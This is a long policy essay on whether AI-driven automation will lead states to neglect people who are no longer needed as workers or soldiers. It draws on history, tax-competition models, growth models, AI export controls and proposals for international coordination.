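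The link between mass armies and taxes on the rich is fairly strong. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage found that countries that mobilised large armies in the First World War raised their top rates much more than countries that did not. Supporters of these taxes said that a state which conscripted poor men to fight should also conscript rich men's money. Scheve and Stasavage later studied inheritance taxes in 19 countries over nearly two centuries. They again found that mass warfare led to higher taxes on wealth, but they found little sign that extending the vote did.

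That last result gives less reason to hope that voters without jobs will simply tax the owners of AI. Many countries let most men vote for decades before they taxed the rich heavily. But governments at war also needed enormous sums, and rich people had money to take, so it is hard to tell how much the appeal to fairness added. Top tax rates fell in the 1980s, when armies were smaller, but by then it was also easier to move money abroad, and voters had elected governments that wanted lower taxes.

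The evidence that war widened the vote is weaker. Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 and most women over 30 in 1918, and many politicians found it hard to deny it to men who had been in the trenches. But the Netherlands gave all men the vote in 1917 and Sweden agreed to equal voting for men and women soon after the war, although both had stayed neutral. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 without a war. People had campaigned for the vote for years in all these countries, and the war may have strengthened their case or only affected when they won.

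States have also used huge numbers of soldiers without giving them political rights. The Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million people in the Second World War and remained a dictatorship. Over a million Indians served overseas in the First World War, but India stayed under British rule for another three decades. Black Americans fought in both world wars and came home to southern states that still kept most of them from voting. A state that needs soldiers has to feed and train them, but it needs to offer them political rights only if it can't compel them to fight or if they can make trouble when they come home.

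Researchers also disagree about whether military rivalry makes governments take more from their people. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions Tilly's idea that wars drive rulers to extract more. It argues that rulers who face competitors at home try to extract as much as they can even without war. If so, peace between states wouldn't make rulers take less. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016) finds that, after 1945, democracies with strong allies responded to military pressure by cutting taxes for a time and shifting public spending towards social programmes, while autocracies with strong allies raised taxes.

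The decline of mass armies offers a partial test of what happens when states stop needing people. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and many European countries followed after the Cold War. None of them took the vote away from the men they no longer called up, and social spending in rich countries kept rising. But those states still needed them as workers and taxpayers. No modern state has stopped needing most of its people for either fighting or work, so this evidence can't show how such a state would treat them.

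Drones have not ended the need for soldiers so far either. They became one of the deadliest weapons in the war in Ukraine, but both sides still needed hundreds of thousands of people to hold ground. Several European countries have since revived or expanded military service.

### Competing for capital

States also compete for capital, meaning machines, buildings and the money to pay for them. If income from capital replaces wages, governments will have to tax that income to support people without work, and the owners of capital can threaten to invest elsewhere. In the basic model of tax competition, which economists developed in the 1980s, each government taxes capital to pay for public services, and investors move it to wherever it earns most after tax. A government that raises its tax therefore loses some capital to its neighbours. Each government considers its own loss but ignores its neighbours'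 gain, so all of them set lower taxes than they would if they decided together.

Suppose two identical countries each have 10 million people and machines worth 500 billion euros. Each government wants as much revenue as possible and charges a yearly tax of 4 per cent of the machines' value. Each collects 20 billion euros and pays every resident 2,000 euros. Suppose also that machines worth 200 billion euros move to the country with the lower tax for each percentage point of difference between the two rates. If the first country cuts its tax to 3 per cent, it will have machines worth 700 billion euros and collect 21 billion. The second will have machines worth 300 billion and collect 12 billion.

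The second country then cuts its own tax, and they keep undercutting each other until both charge 2.5 per cent. Each then has 500 billion euros of machines, as it did at the start, and collects 12.5 billion, but every resident gets 750 euros a year less than before. Neither country has a reason to change its rate, because a cut to 2 per cent would attract another 100 billion of machines but raise only 12 billion in tax, and an increase to 3 per cent would also raise 12 billion. If capital were more mobile, so that 100 billion moved for each tenth of a percentage point, both governments would end up charging 0.5 per cent, and each resident would get 250 euros a year.

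Governments have another reason to keep such taxes low. Machines make workers more productive, so driving machines away also lowers wages. Automation would weaken that reason. If a data centre employs almost nobody and pays no tax, people who live near it get little except noise and higher electricity prices. A government that cared only about its residents would have no reason to host it untaxed. But a government that wanted the data centre for military strength or prestige might subsidise it at its residents' expense.

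#### Tax rates and the global minimum

Governments have cut corporate tax rates much as the model predicts. The OECD's average rate across more than a hundred countries and territories fell from 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent in the early 2020s. Revenue held up better than rates, partly because profits grew and governments closed some exemptions. The average rate has stopped falling in recent years.

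Companies can move profits to a low-tax country without moving any machines there. A subsidiary in that country owns a patent or a brand and charges the rest of the company for using it. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies shifted 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. Low tax rates suit small countries best because they have few profits of their own to tax, so a low rate costs them little revenue and can attract large profits from elsewhere. Ireland's corporate tax revenue roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, excluding the back taxes that a European court ordered Apple to pay.

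In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent for groups with yearly revenue above 750 million euros. If such a group pays only 5 per cent in a tax haven, its home country can collect the other 10, and if the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. A haven then has little reason to set its rate below 15 per cent, since another government would collect the difference. The EU, Britain, Japan and others began applying the rules in 2024.

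The United States objected, and in January 2026 the countries in the agreement exempted groups with American parent companies from the rules that let other countries collect tax on profits made elsewhere. A country can still charge the 15 per cent minimum tax on profits made within its own borders. The exemption covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all American and whose profits might one day be taxed to support people who lose their jobs to AI. An AI company that makes a loss, as OpenAI does, owes little under any tax on profits.

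#### Taxing an AI economy

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood ask how a government should raise money as AI takes over. Taxes on wages will bring in less and less revenue. If labour gets a share *s* of output, these taxes can raise at most *s*/(1 + *εs*) of output, where *ε* measures how much people cut their hours when taxes go up. With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when labour's share is 60 per cent, but under 10 per cent when its share is 10 per cent.

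Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes for as long as people remain the main consumers. A steady consumption tax falls on existing wealth as well as wages, and unlike a tax on the ordinary return to capital, it doesn't discourage saving. By their rough calculation, the United States could replace all its present taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent. They also favour taxing rents from things in fixed supply, such as land and radio frequencies.

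Sales taxes and land taxes should both stand up fairly well to competition between states. An AI company can't avoid a Portuguese sales tax by putting its data centre in Ireland, and a landowner can't move land abroad. But if most Portuguese came to live on payments from the state, any new money would have to come from what the owners of AI spend, and they may live and spend in Dubai.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, when AI systems or a few very rich owners reinvest nearly everything and buy little that a government can tax. A government would then have to tax the AI capital itself. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent of the capital. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. With other plausible assumptions, including capital that grows by 20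 per cent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 per cent.

The model has one economy and one government, so capital cannot move elsewhere and no foreign army can take advantage of the growth the government gives up. Adding a rival makes even a 4 per cent tax look riskier.

### How generous a state could afford to be

Supporting each of the world's 8.2 billion people with 10,000 dollars a year would cost 82 trillion dollars, or about three-quarters of what the world now produces. If prices stayed the same, that share would fall to about 7.5 per cent if output grew tenfold, and to less than 1 per cent if it grew a hundredfold. At 20 per cent growth a year, far faster than any large economy has managed for long, tenfold growth would take about 13 years and hundredfold growth about 25.

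In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that a world made rich by AI could support everyone cheaply even if each person had up to eight children, though it would eventually need a stricter limit on family size. The dollar estimate of that cost would be too low if demand from data centres priced people out of land and energy.

Whether spending even a small share on people is dangerous depends on what a rival could do with the same money. Imagine two states that each produce 100 a year and reinvest 60 in their machines. The harsh one spends the other 40 on its army and nothing on its people. If an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to win, the generous state is safe with an army that costs 20, leaving 20 for its people. If an attacker needs only a tenth more strength than the defender, the generous state has to spend more than 36 on defence, leaving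 less than 4 for its people.

More generally, let *x* be the share of output left after reinvestment, *s* the rival's output as a multiple of the generous state's, and *k* how many times the defender's strength an attacker needs. If the rival spends everything it can on its army, the generous state can safely spend at most *x*(1 − *s*/*k*) of its output on its people. If the rival's output is twice as large and attackers need twice the defender's strength, the generous state has nothing left for its people unless it has allies. Nuclear weapons may raise *k* so far that even a small country could spend nearly all of *x* on its people, as long as AI didn't help a rival find and destroy those weapons before they could be used.

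No large country behaves like the harsh state in the example. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending at 2.5 per cent of output in 2024. Rich democracies spend about 21 per cent of output on social programmes, much of it on pensioners who neither work nor fight, and this has not enabled their rivals to conquer them. If states were already under the pressure Duvenaud describes, they would probably have moved more of that money to their armies. The pressure could still grow if AI let states turn money into military power more quickly.

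#### Falling behind a little each year

The example so far covers a single year, but a generous state could fall further behind over time if giving slows its growth. Suppose two states each start with 100 units of AI capital, which grows by a fifth every year. One gives its people nothing, while the other gives its people 4 per cent of its capital at the start of each year, close to the tax that Korinek and Lockwood suggest. After 17 years the generous state has half as much capital as its rival, and the gap keeps widening.

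If the generous state instead gives its people 4 units every year, its capital never falls below 76 per cent of its rival's. The first payment takes 4 per cent of its capital, but the economy soon grows so large that later payments hardly matter. Together, the payments have the same effect as losing 24 units at the start, and the rest of its capital grows as fast as the rival's. A government can therefore pay a decent fixed income much more safely than a fixed share of a fast-growing economy. But people on a fixed income would become poorer and poorer compared with the owners of AI.

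The danger of having 76 per cent of a rival's power depends on how much an advantage in power raises the chance of winning a war. *Why we live in hierarchies* describes a model of early states in which an attacker with power *F* beats a defender with power *D* with probability *F*ᵃ/(*F*ᵃ + *D*ᵃ). If *a* is 1, a state with 76 per cent of its opponent's power wins about 43 per cent of the time, so a small lead is a poor reason to start a war. If *a* is 4, it wins only 25 per cent of the time, and a state with half its opponent's power wins just 6 per cent. Nobody knows what *a* would be in a war between AI systems. If a small lead in software let one side disable the other's weapons, *a* might be very high.

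The early years would be the most dangerous, because supporting people would still take a large share of output and money invested instead would have the longest time to grow. Many people would also be losing their jobs during those years. A government that got through them could be generous later at very little risk, but by then people might have lost the power to insist on it.

#### When small costs still look wasteful

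Even people who need few resources might lose their support if rulers wanted those resources for something else. Duvenaud imagines people arguing that the energy and materials that keep one human alive could run perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and morally better. Looking after "legacy" humans would then seem irresponsible. A commenter on Davidson's essay expects any given ruler to find at least one such idea more appealing than letting humans keep consuming resources.

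Rivalry doesn't require anyone to believe this, and a government that cares about its people has no reason to. The danger is that people without economic or military value would have to win the argument every time it came up, against AI systems that may be more persuasive.

### The price of giving people a say

Cheap support addresses Duvenaud's worry about cost, but not his worry about participation. A government could afford to pay the bookkeeper 1,000 euros a month and still think that letting her vote on where to build data centres would set it back too far. If a state's AI capital grows by a fifth each year and residents delay it by one year, the state will always have about 17 per cent less than it would have had. That is nearly as large a setback as the permanent fixed payments in the last example.

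But the effects of a year's delay don't compound unless more delays follow. If democratic decisions slowed growth from 20 to 19 per cent a year, a democracy would take about 83 years to fall to half the size of a rival that started level with it. A lot could change in that time. Voters could also decide which choices to keep for themselves and which to leave to faster systems, as they already do when they let a central bank set interest rates.

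People who can vote, sue and publish also find mistakes that rulers miss or hide. After 1958, China's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, partly because officials reported false harvest figures and nobody could safely contradict them. Well-designed AI systems might give rulers the same warnings without asking the public, but this would help only if rulers wanted to hear them. Another commenter on Davidson's essay asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers now.

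Duvenaud's point about activism is harder to answer. When most income comes from the state, every election becomes a fight over people's living standards. Davidson's proposal to give everyone a stake in the market would reduce the conflict, though people might still fight over the size of those stakes. Democracies have so far coped with a similar conflict over pensions.

### States that fall behind

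A state that grows slowly usually survives, whereas a company that can't cover its costs eventually closes. Many of the world's poorest countries still exist despite having been far behind the richest for their entire history. Tanisha Fazal, who studies how states end, counted dozens of state deaths between 1816 and 2000. Most were violent, but very few of the violent ones happened after 1945. Selection pressure is much weaker when the loser ends up with a smaller share of the world economy instead of ceasing to exist.

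Economic competition also affects governments through what voters and rulers want. If people in a slow-growing democracy envy a neighbour's wealth, they may elect a government that copies its policies. But they are unlikely to vote for their own neglect just because neglecting people makes a neighbour's machines multiply faster. A dictator who wants prestige abroad may be happy to copy that policy.

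The usual reply is that a state which falls far enough behind loses its influence even if nobody invades it. Richer states can outbid it for energy, set the rules of trade, and refuse to sell it chips unless it gives them something in return. The bookkeeper could still live quite well in a country with little influence if its stronger neighbours left it alone. So the danger depends on whether somebody is ready to conquer or coerce the states that lag. States usually respect each other's borders, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that this isn't guaranteed.

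### Could the leading powers agree?

Rivals can also agree to hold back. Davidson doubts that competition will force a few dozen leaders of the main countries and AI companies to do something they can all see is disastrous. Governments can regulate companies, few states lead in AI, and AI could help those states negotiate and check one another's promises. He sees the problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but loses if that makes the other cheat in future.

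Suppose two states each get 10 a year if both are generous to their people and 8 if both neglect them. If only one neglects its people, it gets 12 that year and the other gets 6. A state that neglects its people first gains 2 that year, then loses 2 in every later year because its rival does the same. Staying generous is better as long as the state values next year's result more than half as much as this year's, and most governments care about the future that much. But if one year of neglect lets a state disarm its rival forever, the rival can't retaliate, and the state loses this reason to stay generous.

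Davidson himself raises some of the difficulties. An AI system can't easily confirm that a rival's system will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data, and no state would allow that before it trusted the inspector. States that hate each other sometimes refuse deals that would help both. A commenter added that there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation, so the parties may quarrel over their shares. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leaves control to AI systems.

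Davidson is also thinking mainly of the leaders. At worst, he says, they could sit in a bunker or have their brains scanned during ferocious competition, then later take control of what their AI systems had gained. The leaders could bear that, but the bookkeeper, who would have to live through the competition without shelter, could not. Leaders could even agree to keep peace with one another while each neglected the people they no longer needed.

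An agreement that helped her would have to cover what states give their people. Leading powers could, for example, each promise to spend at least 5 per cent of their output on a basic income for their residents. Foreign observers could check those payments more easily than they could inspect an AI system, since millions of people would know whether the money had arrived. No state would then gain an advantage by abandoning its people. The global minimum tax works on the same principle, and it shows that well over a hundred governments can agree to stop undercutting one another. But a powerful country can also refuse terms it dislikes, as the United States did when it stayed outside the main rules and the others accepted it.

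## What geopolitical consolidation would change

A country that is strong enough to refuse shared rules might eventually set the rules for everyone else. Rivalry between states protects people only while they have somewhere else to go. The bookkeeper in Porto has more choice than most, because as an EU citizen she can live and work in 30 other countries: the rest of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Four changes could make that right much less useful to her, even if all 31 countries remained formally independent.

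| Change | Premise that fails | What the bookkeeper would have left |
|---|---|---|
| One state outgrows the rest and can dictate to them | Several independent rivals | At most one country that sets its own terms, and only if it admits her |
| Weaker states come to depend on a leader's AI | Several independent rivals | 30 countries that still differ where the leader doesn't interfere |
| Leading states merge their AI projects | Several independent rivals | 30 countries to live in, but a single source of the best AI |
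| States stay separate but close their borders or align their terms | A rival will admit people, or rivals keep bidding | None if borders close; 30 with nothing better to offer on the aligned terms |

A state that was growing faster than the others could more easily make them dependent on it, and dependent states would find it harder to refuse a request to align their taxes with its own.

### How one state could outgrow the rest

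Large organisations put a lot of effort into getting people to work together. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or mislead each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Dai (2019), a computer engineer, argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that the effort of coordinating people keeps companies from growing ever larger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. If every worker were a copy of one such system and faithfully served the chief executive, nobody would hide mistakes, compete for promotion or need watching.

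Companies could then profit from mergers that are now too hard to manage. For example, one monopoly might make a chip for 20 euros and another might put it into a device at no further cost. A hundred customers would each buy one device, and the most they would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 100 euros. The chip maker earns the most by charging 60 euros. The device maker then charges 80 and sells 20 devices, and together the companies make 1,200 euros. If they merged, their best price for the device would be 60, and they would sell 40 and make 1,600. Customers would also gain from the lower price, which is one reason consolidation can be hard to resist.

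Dai extends the argument from companies to countries. He sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run a whole economy if output were all that mattered. He thinks some countries may nationalise everything productive and put it under one system that serves a supreme leader or a small group. He thinks these countries would then outcompete those that refused. In such a country the state would be the bookkeeper's only employer, shop and AI provider, so she would lose her alternatives at home before she lost any abroad.

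Central planners promised similar savings in the twentieth century. For years, Paul Samuelson's widely used American economics textbook suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output, but it never did. Friedrich Hayek had given one reason in 1945: knowledge of what people want, and of what it takes to make it, is scattered among millions of people, and prices bring it together. Copies of one AI system could gather far more of that knowledge than Soviet officials could. But they might all share a mistaken assumption, and in a country without rival companies, no competitor's better results could expose it. Dai's argument deals with conflicts of interest inside an organisation, so it doesn't solve this problem.

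#### Growth that speeds up with size

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a paper from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, describes another way for a country to pull ahead. At present, an economy twice as large as another usually stays about twice as large if both grow at the same rate. But if machines can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more machines, which produce more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy gets bigger, and the largest economy would grow fastest.

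In the essay's simplest model, an economy that starts at *Y*₀ reaches *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) after *t* years, where *k* measures how strongly size feeds growth. If a bloc starts with 60 of every 100 units of world output and at first grows by 6 per cent a year, everyone else starts with 40 and at first grows by 4 per cent. After ten years they produce 150 and 67 units, and after fifteen years 600 and 100. The bloc's share of world output has then risen from 60 to 86 per cent without it attacking anyone. Less than two years later the formula gives the bloc infinite output, so the model can describe only a limited period.

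The model leaves out trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. To avoid this, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could pass half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

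No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But a country that had produced more than half of world output would still be ahead after such a loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that kept it ahead.

Copying is a much more serious obstacle. Followers can imitate discoveries that the leader had to make itself, as DeepSeek did when it built on American training methods. Rivals can take a robot apart and train their own models on the answers of any model that a company sells access to. American companies would also want to sell AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American system might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed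 for the contract, the German company might keep most of the profit. In this case, competition among companies directly helps to keep states competing.

Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It thinks the likeliest route is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports until they outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try to outgrow the rest of the world. Members of a winning bloc would have reason to worry about their own future. If 51 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of them could then outgrow the remaining 25, though a shared ideology might prevent this.

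A commenter on an online copy of the essay thinks Forethought overestimates copying because, once AI systems do all the research, no human will know the important secrets, so nobody can leak them or be bribed for them. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless they attacked it or cut off its trade. Forethought calls the essay speculative and says most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth so much.

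A country could fall far behind the leading state without its people becoming poor. If world output grew a hundredfold and one state produced 99 per cent of it, the other countries together would still produce as much as the whole world does today. Portugal could afford good hospitals with its share. But its residents would be in danger because the leading state could buy or take whatever it wanted from them, and no other state could stop it.

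### Depending on another country's AI

Countries have long relied on foreign technology. *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) cites estimates that, for most countries, foreign technology accounts for around 90 per cent or more of the productivity growth that comes from technology. But if two countries quarrel, a supplier in one can switch off an AI service used in the other, whereas a farmer who has already bought a foreign tractor can keep driving it.

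On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own foreign staff, so Anthropic switched the models off for all customers. The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had been shown exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

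The government restored access to Mythos first for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then relaxed the controls on 30 June, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The bookkeeper might hardly have noticed, since Anthropic's older models and other companies' assistants were still available. But Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Switching between American companies therefore doesn't protect a customer against the government they all obey.

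A country could run its own models instead, but it would need chips, and the United States controls many of those too. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. A Brazilian company therefore needs American permission to import these chips for an independent data centre, while an American company building in Brazil doesn't.

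A country that leads in AI can demand more from another country when that country's next best offer is worse, just as a company can with a customer. Suppose American AI adds 20 billion euros a year to Portugal's output, while an open Chinese model would add 15 billion. Switching would cost Portugal 10 billion, or 2 billion a year over five years. The US government could then demand concessions worth up to 7 billion a year before Portugal would do better to switch. It might ask Portugal to drop a tax on AI companies, which would leave Portugal with less to spend on the bookkeeper. Canada has already faced this kind of pressure without depending on anyone's AI. In June 2025 it withdrew its tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over the tax.

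A leading state could also use this power well, for example by refusing chips to a dictatorship until it released political prisoners. But the leading state's own voters and officials would decide whether to do so, and the people affected could not vote in its elections or easily move there.

Dependence can be mutual. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Although the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on American protection, this gives them some bargaining power over the United States that Portugal lacks, because it has nothing comparable to withhold.

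### Merged projects and closed borders

The American and Chinese governments might one day decide that racing each other was too dangerous and put their largest AI projects under joint control. They could then test each model for longer, since neither would fear falling behind. In an earlier post, Dai suggested that AI systems might find this sort of union easier than people do, by merging their goals into one shared set. A joint system might weight American aims at 60 per cent and Chinese aims at 40. The bookkeeper's interests would count only as far as one of those governments cared about them.

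A merger would also leave Portugal with a worse second choice. If the joint project stopped publishing open models, and the best remaining alternative added only 5 billion euros a year to Portugal's output, the most the project's owners could demand would rise from 7 billion to 17 billion. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists other dangers that would affect everyone. Spies and thieves would concentrate on one target, an accident there could affect the whole world, and a single organisation would probably work less on finding faults in its systems than many competing ones would.

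Governments considered something like this in 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all nuclear activity that could lead to weapons, and that no country be able to veto punishments. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. Each side would have had to trust the other when it was most exposed, and a merger of AI projects would raise the same difficulty.

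People can lose the ability to escape by moving elsewhere even if power remains evenly spread. The northern US states had abolished slavery, but the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required their officials to help return people who escaped from the South. The fifteen or so free states then offered runaways little safety, so thousands went on to Canada, where the act didn't apply and they were much safer. A modern version might be an agreement among governments to return anyone who left their country without permission. Automated cameras and identity checks would make such an agreement easy to enforce.

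### What divided power has done

Milner and Solstad give the most systematic evidence that countries adopt technology faster when power is divided among states. They follow 20 important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two hundred years. For each country, technology and year, they compare how quickly use per person grew with how concentrated power was among states. Their index of concentration rises with the sum of each state's squared share of power. Five equal powers give a sum of 0.20, while one power with 60 per cent and four with 10 per cent each give 0.40.

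Countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated among states. Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption, which is consistent with concentration affecting adoption. Milner and Solstad explain this with a model in which established companies pay a government to block a new technology and consumers reward it for allowing one. If power is evenly spread, the government is more likely to face a challenge from a state of similar strength, so falling behind technologically is more dangerous. The companies also have less reason to resist, because a defeat would hurt them too. Milner and Solstad suggest that a few dominant states can also cooperate more easily to keep technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology.

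The data include more than 90,000 observations, but every country shares the same concentration figure in a given year, which leaves fewer than two hundred yearly figures. Those figures are likely to move in a few long swings, so anything else that changed over the same decades could account for part of the pattern. Milner and Solstad also find that periods of divided power had more wars, more military disputes and more military spending.

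Competition between states can speed the adoption of technology without improving how governments treat people. In 1931, Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. "Either we do it, or we shall go under," he said. This fear of foreign rivals then brought tractors quickly to Soviet farms, but it did not stop the government from taking the peasants' grain, and millions of them starved.

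Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, makes a broader case for division in *Escape from Rome* (2019). Rome at its height ruled perhaps four-fifths of Europe's people, and no later ruler came close. In China, one dynasty after another reunited most of the country. Scheidel argues that Europe's lasting division made modern economic growth possible. Rulers who were always short of money had to bargain with merchants and nobles, and people with unwelcome ideas could take them to another court. Portugal turned down Columbus, who then got his ships from Spain. Scheidel accepts that division also brought centuries of war.

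The historian R. Bin Wong and the economist Jean-Laurent Rosenthal argued in *Before and Beyond Divergence* (2011) that Europe benefited from its divisions largely by accident. War drove manufacturers behind city walls, where workers cost more, which gave them more reason to use machines. They think war did Europe mostly harm at the time, while China's empire gave its people long periods of peace, a huge market and light taxes. In the eighteenth century the empire also stored grain on a vast scale against famine. A villager in 1750 might well have preferred life in China to life in one of Europe's competing states, even though her great-grandchildren would have been better off in Europe.

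There is better evidence that division among states helped people who could move. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, he also forbade ordinary Protestants to leave France, but perhaps 200,000 got out. Brandenburg offered them land and years without tax because it wanted their skills. Several times as many stayed, and they had to convert or worship in secret. Division did still less for people whom the rival states wanted to rule rather than recruit. In the 1880s, several European states competed for territory in Africa, and the people living there had no say in which state ruled them.

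### Coordination and exit

Duvenaud argues that rivalry will push states to neglect their people. No state could safely hold back alone, so his argument points towards strong global coordination. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the biggest reason for hope was that well-behaved AI systems could warn people of what was coming and help them agree on a response. But he also said that people may see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, citing the First World War. If he is right about rivalry, a good outcome won't last unless the same agreement binds everyone who could pull ahead.

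People who favour a multipolar world fear what would happen to anyone who opposed a single world authority. Edward Gibbon wrote in the 1770s that a tyrant's enemy in the Europe of his day could find refuge across the nearest border, but that when one man ruled the Roman world, it became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". Immanuel Kant, who wanted a league of nations to end war, warned in 1795 that a single world state would become a soulless despotism. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* claims that unipolar government has historically been linked to totalitarianism. But nobody has ever governed the whole world, so the evidence for this has to come from centralised countries that still had neighbours.

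Both fears are reasonable, and how far they conflict depends on what the coordination covers.

#### A narrow treaty

A treaty could forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of that size would occupy 100,000 chips for more than nine months, so inspectors would have to visit only the largest data centres and wouldn't need to read anybody's messages. Each country would keep its own taxes, borders and laws on speech, so the bookkeeper would have the same 30 alternatives as before.

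A treaty like this may not stay narrow, though. If the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard keeps halving every eight months, after four years a model as capable as the forbidden one would need only about 1,600 chips for the same nine months. The inspectors would have to lower the limit and search many more buildings, and they might eventually want to control research papers too. The treaty also wouldn't stop states from cutting support for their residents to buy weapons it allowed.

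Geopolitical consolidation could increase other countries' dependence on the present AI leaders. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to build nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could similarly let the present leaders keep systems that nobody else may build. A limit that applied equally to everyone would reduce dependence, because other countries could catch up to it.

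#### A world authority

A world authority over taxes, movement and speech would address more of Duvenaud's fears. It could tax the owners of AI without driving them to another country, stop engineers from taking forbidden work to a state that allowed it, and suppress instructions for making weapons. But the same powers would leave people with no other government to turn to if they thought the tax was unfair or if the authority shut down their newspaper.

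A Portuguese voter would have little say in a world government. Portugal has about 0.13 per cent of the world's people, so their votes would rarely decide even a fair world election. Voters would also have no foreign country to compare with their own, so they might never learn that shorter hospital queues were possible. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let people have AI that could help them organise against those in power. A world government would have the same reason to refuse, and its critics would have no other country from which to get a better assistant.

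#### Writing in exit and voice

The easier it is for states to leave a treaty, the less it protects everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. An AI treaty could make withdrawal slow and difficult for governments and still protect people's right to leave their country, by requiring every member to let its residents emigrate and to accept a certain number of refugees. It could also require inspectors to publish their findings and give companies and researchers an independent court in which to appeal if they are refused permission.

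A world authority could offer something like exit by dividing the world into regions with different taxes and services and letting everyone move among them. This is how the European Union works for the bookkeeper. But a world authority could withdraw her choice, and a written promise may not be enough to prevent that. The Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to leave freely, but none could use it until the central government was collapsing. Britain was able to leave the EU under a similar clause in 2020 because it had kept its own army, courts and tax office. Regions of a world government would need comparable power to leave, and that power would also let them break the rules the authority existed to enforce.

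The best compromise may be for states to agree on minimum terms. If states promised to spend at least 5 per cent of output on residents' incomes, for example, any of them could still spend 8 per cent to attract people. Fixing the figure at exactly 5 per cent would end that competition. Similarly, people would still have alternatives under a treaty that guaranteed a minimum level of free speech, but not under one that required every state to forbid the same things.

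AI agents could make agreements between states more credible without a powerful central enforcer. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes agents that can read one another's code to check in advance whether the other side will keep an agreement. This would work only if each side could be sure that the other was running the code it had inspected.

### Where the leading powers stand

The United States and China are much closer to exchanging warnings than to either a treaty or a merger. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while Beijing called them an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*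 (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

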